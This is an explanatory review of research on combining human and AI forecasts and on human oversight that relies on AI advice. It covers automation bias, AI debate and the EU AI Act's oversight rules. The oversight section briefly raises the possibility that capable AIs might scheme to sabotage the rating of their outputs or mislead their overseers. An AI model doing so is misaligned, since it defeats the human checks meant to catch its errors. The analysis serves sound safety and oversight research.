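Even if an assistant makes people more accurate without making them overconfident, they may still be less accurate than the AI alone. An organisation that cares only about accuracy would then do better to use the AI's forecasts directly. On average, across many kinds of task, people working with AI do better than people alone but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever is better. That finding mostly concerns people who see an AI's answer and then make the final decision. Combining separate human and AI forecasts can produce a more accurate forecast than either, but the gains tend to be small and depend on people and the AI making different mistakes.

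### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

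| People with AI compared with | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, on decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

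On average, there was augmentation but no synergy. Forecasting is closer to the decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, than to creative tasks such as writing or drawing. The positive figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant.

The benefit of people working with AI over people working alone may be exaggerated. It tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such sign when they compared the human and AI together with the better of the two alone.

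That comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores, which depend partly on luck. The bias is at most about 0.08 standard deviations if people and AI are equally good and the experiment has 50 people per group, and it shrinks as the gap between them widens. A more practical objection is that a manager often doesn't know in advance whether the staff or the AI will be better, so combining them may be a sensible precaution even if the combination usually does a little worse than the better one.

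*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence suggests that the losses are not disappearing as AI improves. The average loss of 0.35 in the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues comes from 54 experiments with generative AI. Without eight experiments with unusual results, the loss is 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

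### Why it matters who is better

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That would explain why people working with an AI did better than people alone at classifying birds, but worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews.

For numerical forecasts there is a simpler explanation, which doesn't require people to be good at judging the AI. Suppose people always move 30% of the way towards the AI's forecast, which is roughly what they do in many experiments. Suppose also that the better forecaster has a typical error of 10, the other has a typical error of 15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. If the person is the better forecaster, the combined error is about 9.0, which is lower than either one's alone. If the AI is better, the combined error is about 11.5, which is much lower than the person's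 15 but higher than the AI's 10. The results differ because a weight of 30% is about right for a weaker adviser and much too low for a stronger one.

This doesn't work for yes-or-no answers, because nobody can move 30% of the way from "yes" to "no". Someone who follows the AI in a random 30% of disagreements will have an accuracy between the AI's and what theirs would be alone. To beat both, as in the bird task, people must have some idea of when the AI is right.

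Either explanation makes it less likely that people can improve on the best AI forecasters, since those systems are now better than most of their users. Dividing the work differently might help. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average synergy of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 2026 update found more synergy when people and AI divided the work (p = 0.031), but it tested many characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons.

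Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a system assigning whole questions to either a person or an AI needs information about where each is better. That information will be incomplete if the person relies on evidence the system doesn't have, which is often the reason for asking a person at all.

### Whether feedback would change the result

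The experiments may have been too short for people to learn how to use the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session, 30 questions, no practice and no feedback. Participants were told the right answers during the experiment in only 10 of the 74 papers.

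The researchers then compared synergy with and without this feedback. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which serve a similar purpose to confidence intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The clearest difference was in experiments with explanations, where synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI was right. This is plausible, because an explanation can make a wrong answer as persuasive as a right one.

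But the evidence is thin. Only 24 of the 370 results combine feedback with explanations, and the average for that combination could still be zero or negative. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so other features of the experiments with feedback could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the link is correlational. They adjusted for the characteristics in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out characteristics that nobody recorded.

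The studies with feedback also have little to do with geopolitical or economic forecasting. A preprint of the reanalysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026), lists tasks such as sorting recyclables, screening baggage and classifying images. The closest to forecasting are predicting basketball games and whether offenders will reoffend. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder, and forecasters usually face both. A press release about the study, idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), also lists its relevance to generative AI as an open question.

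### Why different errors matter

If a person and an AI make exactly the same mistakes, combining their forecasts doesn't improve accuracy. If they are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the error variance by (1 + r)/2. Averaging halves the variance when r is 0 but reduces it by only 5% when r is 0.9.

When one forecaster is better, giving some weight to the weaker one helps only if

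correlation between their errors < stronger forecaster's typical error / weaker forecaster's typical error

A person with a typical error of 12.5 can improve the forecasts of an AI with a typical error of 10 if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of AI forecasting, likewise says that when models are combined, a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

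Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation between the errors of people and GPT-5 models. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench questions and 0.216 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Taken at face value, the ForecastBench figure leaves almost no room for improvement, since averaging equally accurate human and AI forecasts would reduce squared error by less than 2%.

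However, a high correlation is almost inevitable on yes-or-no questions. Imagine events that each have a true chance of 50%. A person and an AI both miss that figure by about 10 percentage points, and their misses are completely unrelated. Their errors are still highly correlated when measured against what happened, because both are far too low whenever the event happens and far too high whenever it doesn't:

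correlation = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

Here 0.25 is the variance of the outcome, which nobody can predict, and 0.01 is the variance of each forecaster's error in estimating the probability. Averaging the two forecasts would cut the expected Brier score only from 0.26 to 0.255, but that is half of the avoidable error. So 0.963 doesn't show that people and models misjudge the chances in the same way.

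Something also seems to be wrong with the ForecastBench data in this study. The human forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that people would get by always answering 50%. Telling the model to reason like a contrarian cut its error from 0.451 to 0.216, as one might expect if the usual forecasts tended to favor the wrong outcome. The sample may be unusual, or the forecasts or outcomes may have been coded incorrectly. Either way, the figure is a poor guide to how similar human and AI forecasts are.

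In the social science results, people's errors in predicting the size of effects overlapped only slightly with the model's, so combining their forecasts could improve accuracy. But people were much more accurate than the model, and Byun and Wilder's cautious way of combining the two reduced the error by just 3%. Correcting people's forecasts for their own systematic errors, without any AI, had already halved it. Asking the model to be a contrarian made it less accurate but raised the gain from combining to 6%. This was the only case in which changing the instructions made the correlation between the model's errors and people's negative.

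Byun and Wilder also explain why people may be right to hesitate before using an AI whose quality they don't know. Someone who knows exactly how human and AI errors are related can benefit from any new information in the AI's forecast. Someone who doesn't know can be sure of benefiting only if

overlap in errors < AI's minimum informativeness × share of noise in the person's forecasts

Overlap is the covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and informativeness is the covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If the minimum informativeness is 0.5 and 40% of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, the overlap has to be below 0.2 for some use of the AI to be certain to help. If only 10% is noise, the overlap has to be below 0.05, so less overlap is acceptable when the person is a better forecaster. If the errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, some use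 of the AI is certain to help as long as it is at all informative.

### When to mix a model with another forecast

With a record of past forecasts, there is no need to guess. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, study how far to move an existing probability g, from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, towards a language model's probability f. If y is the outcome, coded 0 or 1, the best weight on the model is

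λ = −average of (f − g)(g − y) / average of (f − g)²

This extends the earlier rule for how far to move towards advice to cases where forecasts are systematically too high or too low. The model's weight depends on whether the existing forecast tends to be wrong in the direction the model indicates. Suppose the model is always 15 percentage points below the market, and events happen 3 points less often than the market implied. The best weight for the model is then 3/15 = 0.2. If the market gives an interest rate cut a 70% chance and the model gives it 55%, the mixed forecast is 67%. The model improves the market's forecasts even though it is off by 12 points on average and the market by only 3.

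Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions with four open models that had no web search. The best model's Brier score was 0.0946, 25% worse than the existing forecasts, which scored 0.0757 after a correction for calibration. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, lowered the score to 0.0732, a 3.4% improvement (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

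How much the models helped depended on the competing forecast. On Polymarket, the improvement was tiny and not statistically significant. On Manifold and INFER, two other forecasting platforms, it was at least about ten times as large. The average weight on the models fell from 0.20 for the quarter of questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 for the quarter with the most. In the rate cut example, a weight of 0.03 would change the market's 70% to 69.6%. A large crowd has probably already found most of what a model knows, although Tiwari and colleagues note that the relationship between participation and weight is observational.

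They also found that showing the model the existing forecast first roughly halved how much it could add. People have the same problem with advice. Once a forecaster has seen a number, their own estimate contains less independent information. An organisation that wants to combine human and model forecasts should therefore collect both before revealing either.

These results come from models much weaker than today's, and the researchers generated the models' forecasts retrospectively. A test on 1,173 later questions also showed an improvement, but the interval around it included zero. The existing forecasts came from crowds, markets and statistics, so the study doesn't show whether one person can improve on a top AI forecaster. The formula would apply to that case too, with g as the AI's forecast and f as the person's. Fixed equal weights are riskier. In the venture tournament, averaging the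 best investor's ranking with the best model's did worse than the model's ranking alone.

Forecasts that combine human and AI judgments may also need their calibration checked. Nalisnick and colleagues show that common ways of combining a model's probabilities with a person's answers don't preserve the person's calibration. This is partly because a bare "yes" doesn't show how sure the person was. Asking for a probability keeps that information.

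### Markets and tiebreakers

People and AI can combine their judgments in a betting market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which researchers and trained software agents bet on whether published findings would replicate. The experiment also included markets with people alone in three of the six fields, so we can check for synergy there. The table shows the average gap between the final price and the outcome.

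| Field | Agents alone | People alone | People and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.411 |
| Sociology | 0.472 | 0.536 | 0.424 |
| Psychology | 0.528 | 0.378 | 0.523 |
| Average | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.453 |

The mixed markets beat both alternatives in sociology and, narrowly, in economics. In psychology, adding the agents eliminated people's advantage. Across the three fields, people alone did slightly better than the mixed markets. Each field had only five findings, and one sociology finding accounts for nearly all of the difference between the mixed and human markets in that field. The experiment therefore gives little support to Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives. The agents also learned from past replications and were not language models.

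A simple rule for yes-or-no judgments, the hybrid confirmation tree, has been tested on more data. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used existing data on 41,000 decisions to compare this rule with showing people the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

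The rule worked because people ignored too much good advice. In 21% of cases, the AI disagreed with them and was right. They switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. In another 13% of cases, the AI disagreed and was wrong. People then kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The rule therefore gains about 8 points from the first kind of disagreement and loses about 4 from the second. With a less accurate AI, it could lose more than it gains.

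The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rule uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised person works alone. Beating advised people also doesn't guarantee synergy. Where advised people did worse than the AI alone, the rule narrowed the gap. The datasets cover subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests, but not geopolitical forecasting. Still, losses from giving people AI advice don't mean their judgment is worthless, since the same kind of people contributed more when they judged independently.

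### What shared advice does to a crowd

Many organisations average the forecasts of several people, and an AI that helps each of them can still make the average worse. If n forecasters each have an error variance of v, and any two of them have errors with a correlation of r, the error variance of their average is

v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The table applies this to ten people. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements.

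| | Each person's error variance | Correlation | Average's error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Same modest AI for everyone | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.448 |
| Same strong AI for everyone | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.246 |

With the modest AI, each person's error variance falls by 30%, but the crowd's rises by 60% because everybody's forecast now contains the AI's mistakes, which no longer cancel out. With v at 0.7, the crowd gets worse whenever the correlation rises above one third. Statisticians sometimes express the loss as an effective number of independent forecasters, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), a measure that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish. The modest AI reduces this number from 3.6 to 1.6. The strong AI makes people's errors even more alike, but it is accurate enough that the crowd still improves.

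It would often be better to average the people's forecasts first and then add the AI's. Suppose the AI's forecast has an error variance of 0.9, and its errors are unrelated to anyone else's. If all ten people move halfway towards it, each person's error variance falls from 1 to 0.475, but the crowd's rises slightly, from 0.28 to 0.295. The AI's forecast then has a weight of 0.5 in the average, about twice the best weight when combining it with a crowd of ten. If the people forecast without the AI and someone then gives its forecast a weight of 0.24 in the final average, the crowd's error variance falls to 0.21.

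Chakravorti and colleagues cite work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice improved individuals' accuracy but harmed the wisdom of the crowd. In the trial of 991 people, though, the assistants did not consistently make the median forecast less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence, because many people can privately consult the same source without realising that others are too. A manager who sees ten similar forecasts may therefore mistake them for ten independent opinions.

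Sharing forecasts already makes people more likely to be wrong together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams and found that two members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two members of different teams. Shared training made no difference. Teaching everyone the same forecasting method may therefore be safer for a crowd than giving everyone the same forecast, though an AI assistant can do both.

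Giving people different AIs would help only if the AIs made different mistakes. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites evidence that language models from different companies make correlated errors, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated. Giving forecasters different evidence may matter more than giving them different AIs. One analyst could ask the AI about a country's economy and another about its army, or some could forecast without AI. An organisation could test this by randomly withholding the AI from half its forecasters and comparing the accuracy of the two groups' average forecasts as well as their members' individual scores.

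## What this means for human oversight that relies on AI advice

Human oversight means people checking, approving or stopping what an AI system does or proposes. It is partly forecasting, because someone deciding whether to approve a payment or a change to a hospital's records must first estimate the chance that it will do harm. The overseer stops the action if that chance is above some threshold. If stopping it costs $15,000 and the harm would cost $100,000, the threshold is 15%, because above that, approving costs more on average than stopping.

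Suppose the true risk is 20% and the overseer's own estimate is 22%. Working alone, the overseer would rightly stop the action. But an AI puts the risk at 5%, and the overseer gives its advice a weight of 0.6:

22% + 0.6 × (5% − 22%) = 11.8%

The final estimate is below 15%, so the overseer approves an action with an expected cost of $20,000 in order to save $15,000.

This error would barely matter in a forecasting tournament, because moving from 22% to 11.8% worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.006. Here it reverses the decision, and so would giving the advice any weight above 0.41. People often give advice about that much weight. With the average weights that Bailey and colleagues found, this overseer would end at 15.7% and stop the action if the adviser was described neutrally, but would end at 13.8% and approve it if the adviser sounded expert.

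### A check that depends on the system it checks

Suppose a system reviews its own proposals and wrongly clears 20% of the harmful ones, and a person working independently would also miss 20%. Between them they would miss only 4%. Now suppose the person simply accepts the system's assurance 60% of the time and checks independently otherwise. The share of harmful proposals that get through is

0.2 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 13.6%

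That is more than three times as many, although the organisation still has two checks on paper.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the system's. Someone who reads the system's summary of a file before opening it may check only the parts the summary mentions. A system that misunderstands what an action will do is also likely to misjudge the action's risk, so its advice will tend to be reassuring when the overseer most needs a warning. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, also raise the possibility that more capable AIs could scheme and sabotage the rating of their outputs. Using a different company's model as the adviser would help, but less than it seems to if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

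### Confidence and second opinions

An overseer can often ask a colleague for a second opinion, which is worth doing if it might change the decision. An overseer who puts the risk at 11.8%, give or take 8 points, has a reason to ask because the risk might be above 15%, but one who thinks the same estimate is accurate to within 2 points does not. AI advice that makes overseers more confident but no more accurate would therefore remove a safeguard, even if their estimates stayed the same.

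No experiment seems to have measured whether AI advice makes people ask for fewer second opinions. The closest evidence, on confidence, comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which people judged claims about COVID-19 after talking to AI. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% when a single AI advised them and by 9.9% when two AIs argued opposite sides. People who have become surer of a wrong answer are presumably less likely to ask for a second opinion.

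Asking for help only when unsure isn't a very reliable way to catch mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people who had read an AI debate were right 61.3% of the time. The 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Sending the other judgments, about 72% of the total, to a colleague would have covered about 82% of the mistakes, while sending the same number chosen at random would have covered about 72%. Organisations should therefore also review a random sample of confident approvals.

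### Checking research with and without ChatGPT

The closest randomized evidence on whether AI help makes people better or worse at checking work comes from a social science study, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. "AI-led" teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the article, data or code themselves.

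Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up. A "major" error was one that could affect the study's claims.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
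| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors than human-only teams (95% interval 0.30 to 1.74), after adjusting for differences such as team size and skill. The abstract of an earlier working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, reports a gap of 0.7.

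The gap is statistically significant, but much of it comes from one group. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than all the other groups. Of the errors in the studies that the organisers already knew about, AI-assisted teams missed about 4 percentage points more than human-only teams did, a difference that chance could easily explain. The teams overall missed an average of 85% of these errors, so having a person check the work was a weak safeguard with or without AI.

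The trial gives little direct support to the obvious explanation for the gap, overreliance. AI-assisted teams that sent ChatGPT more prompts tended to find more errors, though these differences weren't significant. Perhaps time spent on prompts left less time for reading the code.

The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and today's models would probably find many more errors. Brodeur and colleagues treat the AI-led result as a lower bound on what AI could do. The trial covered only 12 studies, and participants became co-authors however well they did, so some may not have tried very hard. ChatGPT helped people check other researchers' work, not its own, so the trial doesn't test the risk that an AI adviser shares the mistakes of the AI whose work it checks.

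### When the adviser is wrong

Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when an AI adviser argues for a wrong answer. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true before and after three rounds of conversation with AI. In 448 sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. In another 448, two GPT-4o debaters argued for opposite answers. Participants could question the AI in both kinds of session.

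Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, but accuracy fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The table shows the single-adviser results.

| Person's first answer | Adviser's answer | Sessions | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

People who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time after talking to a single adviser who was wrong, but only 12% to 20% of them did so after a debate, depending on how confident they had been. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after a debate. It was 0.335 after talking to a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time.

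The comparison favours debate because the adviser was wrong half the time, and few organisations would use such an adviser. The table implies that people were right in about 84% of sessions where the adviser was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would match debate. Debate is therefore most useful as a safeguard against an adviser that is unreliable, untested or possibly deceptive.

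Carro and colleagues got a similar result with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. But the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages also suggest that the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the difference between their final scores could be chance.

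Several commercial models did the same judging task and were right 85% to 93% of the time without any debate or instructions to hold a particular belief. Debate clearly improved only one of them, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is more promising for human overseers than for weaker AI ones. This fits the improvements, but even Claude Sonnet 4 was still far more accurate after debate than the people were.

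### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a simpler protection, showing people what the AI found but not its conclusion. The task was to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%.

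The researchers then gave different groups of people different parts of the AI's output. On those 280 sentences, search results and quotations from sources raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict, which people couldn't see, was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same danger, that a rater whom the AI has "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

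Seeing two opposing AI arguments had no detectable effect, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. This seems to conflict with the other debate experiments, but here each side argued only once and nobody could ask questions. Together, the experiments suggest that full debates and evidence without a verdict can both protect people from a wrong adviser, but that a verdict and argument from a single adviser do not.

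### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

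Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

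Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. While the amendment was under negotiation, Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that delay could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside the rules. That remains possible for private companies' systems under the final text.

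The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias looks weak. People in the DeepMind experiments saw several warnings that the AI's information could mislead them, but still relied too much on its verdicts. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on providers, the law neglects the design and context that cause the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. For example, a software company can display a warning, but the employer decides how many cases each overseer must review per hour.

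The rule requiring two people is more promising, but both start from a match the AI has already proposed. Their judgments would be more independent if each person first compared the image with several candidates without knowing which one the AI had chosen.

### Whether people can do what the law assumes

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He argues that requiring a human overseer can then make things worse, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. Green would require institutions to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. He has since added that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

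Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reply in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the evidence is mixed, and that people have caught automated systems' errors in some settings. They propose four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce risk. On this view, oversight fails when one of these conditions is not met, and organisations can often supply what is missing.

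The overseer in the opening example can stop the action, is free to do so and wants to prevent harm. But the overseer's knowledge of the situation is flawed because part of it comes from the AI. Giving a conscientious employee a stop button is therefore not enough to satisfy Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

The DeepMind results count against the strongest version of Green's claim. When people took over the 280 least certain sentences and saw the AI's evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the researchers achieved this by first measuring where people were better than the AI, testing different displays and combining several people's answers. That is close to what Green wants institutions to do, so his criticism of untested oversight still stands.

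There are reasons besides accuracy to involve people. Jain and colleagues argue that people will still have to say what they value, especially in new situations, and that nobody should fully trust AI raters that might be scheming. These are good reasons to keep people in charge, but they don't make a person who follows the AI's advice any better at spotting errors.

### Ignoring good warnings

Overseers can also do harm by trusting AI too little. Suppose the true risk is again 20%, but the overseer's own estimate is 8% and the AI's is 25%. If the overseer gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3, the final estimate is 13.1% and the overseer wrongly approves the action. With a weight of 0.6, which caused the mistake in the earlier example, the final estimate is 18.2% and the overseer correctly stops the action.

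This kind of mistake is common in the experiments. A quarter of the people who started with a wrong answer about COVID-19 kept it after talking to an adviser who argued for the right one. In the DeepMind experiments, hiding the AI's reasoning and verdicts led people to make more mistakes on sentences the AI had judged correctly. People who saw only the evidence got about a fifth of these sentences wrong, compared with 14% for people who saw the reasoning and verdicts.

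Useful warnings can also look unreliable. Imagine 1,000 proposed actions, of which 10 are harmful. An AI flags nine of the harmful ones and 41 harmless ones. Although 82% of its warnings are false alarms, a flagged action still has an 18% chance of being harmful. That is above the 15% threshold, so an overseer with no other information should stop all 50. But people tend to lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and an overseer who sees more than four false alarms for every correct warning may well start ignoring the warnings.

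One possible answer is to let an AI's warning send an action for review, but not let its reassurance override a person's own concern. Both examples would then end safely, though more harmless actions would be stopped. No trial seems to have tested this rule. It makes most sense where harm is much worse than delay, and least where delay is itself dangerous, as in emergency medicine.

### Practices the evidence supports

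The DeepMind experiments directly support showing people the AI's sources without its verdict, which is also easy to do. Overseers can also write down their own estimate first, a sensible precaution with less evidence behind it. When a decision is important enough to justify the time, a debate between two AIs is better than a single adviser of doubtful reliability, provided overseers can read several rounds and preferably ask questions.

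Having several people judge separately also helps. When Jain and colleagues gave people the AI's evidence, individuals were correct about 75% of the time on the 280 difficult sentences, and their majority vote was correct 85% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, group votes were correct 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% afterwards. Discussion after the debate added nothing, so voting may be a better use of people's time than meeting to discuss the question.

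Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure saves a lot of work, but it leaves many of the AI's mistakes unchecked. The DeepMind figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, and that nobody would check roughly 125 of them because the AI's confidence in those sentences was high. An organisation that uses this method should also have people check a random sample of the confident cases.

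Arrangements that work need regular retesting. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same, now more practised, pool of people, individuals working without help scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Showing people evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them do worse than they did with no help. A new model could change the results just as much as more experienced staff could.

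### How far forecasting results carry over

Findings about how people use advice probably apply best to oversight, since an overseer given a risk estimate of 5% is in much the same position as a forecaster given a probability. Findings about accuracy apply less well. AI forecasters now match top humans on ordinary questions, but that is weak evidence of how well a system can estimate the chance that its own plan will fail. Average scores can also mislead overseers, because an adviser that is slightly more accurate overall may still be worse at recognising rare disasters.

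Forecasters and overseers may also lose something when they leave the thinking to AI. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) argues that the process of producing a forecast is often valuable, as well as the final number. For an overseer, that process includes learning how a system behaves, which they may need to know when the AI's advice is wrong or unavailable.

Overseers can often check facts immediately, for example by running the code they are reviewing, while someone forecasting next year's election has to wait for the result. But when overseers stop an action, they may never find out whether it would have done harm. If they learn only about the harmful actions they approved, they can't tell how many of their refusals were unnecessary.

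An organisation can avoid this problem by planting proposals it already knows to be harmful or harmless in the normal workload. It can give people the AI's advice on a random half of them and count how many of each kind they stop with and without the advice. With 100 harmful cases in each half, a catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the results would be available the same day.
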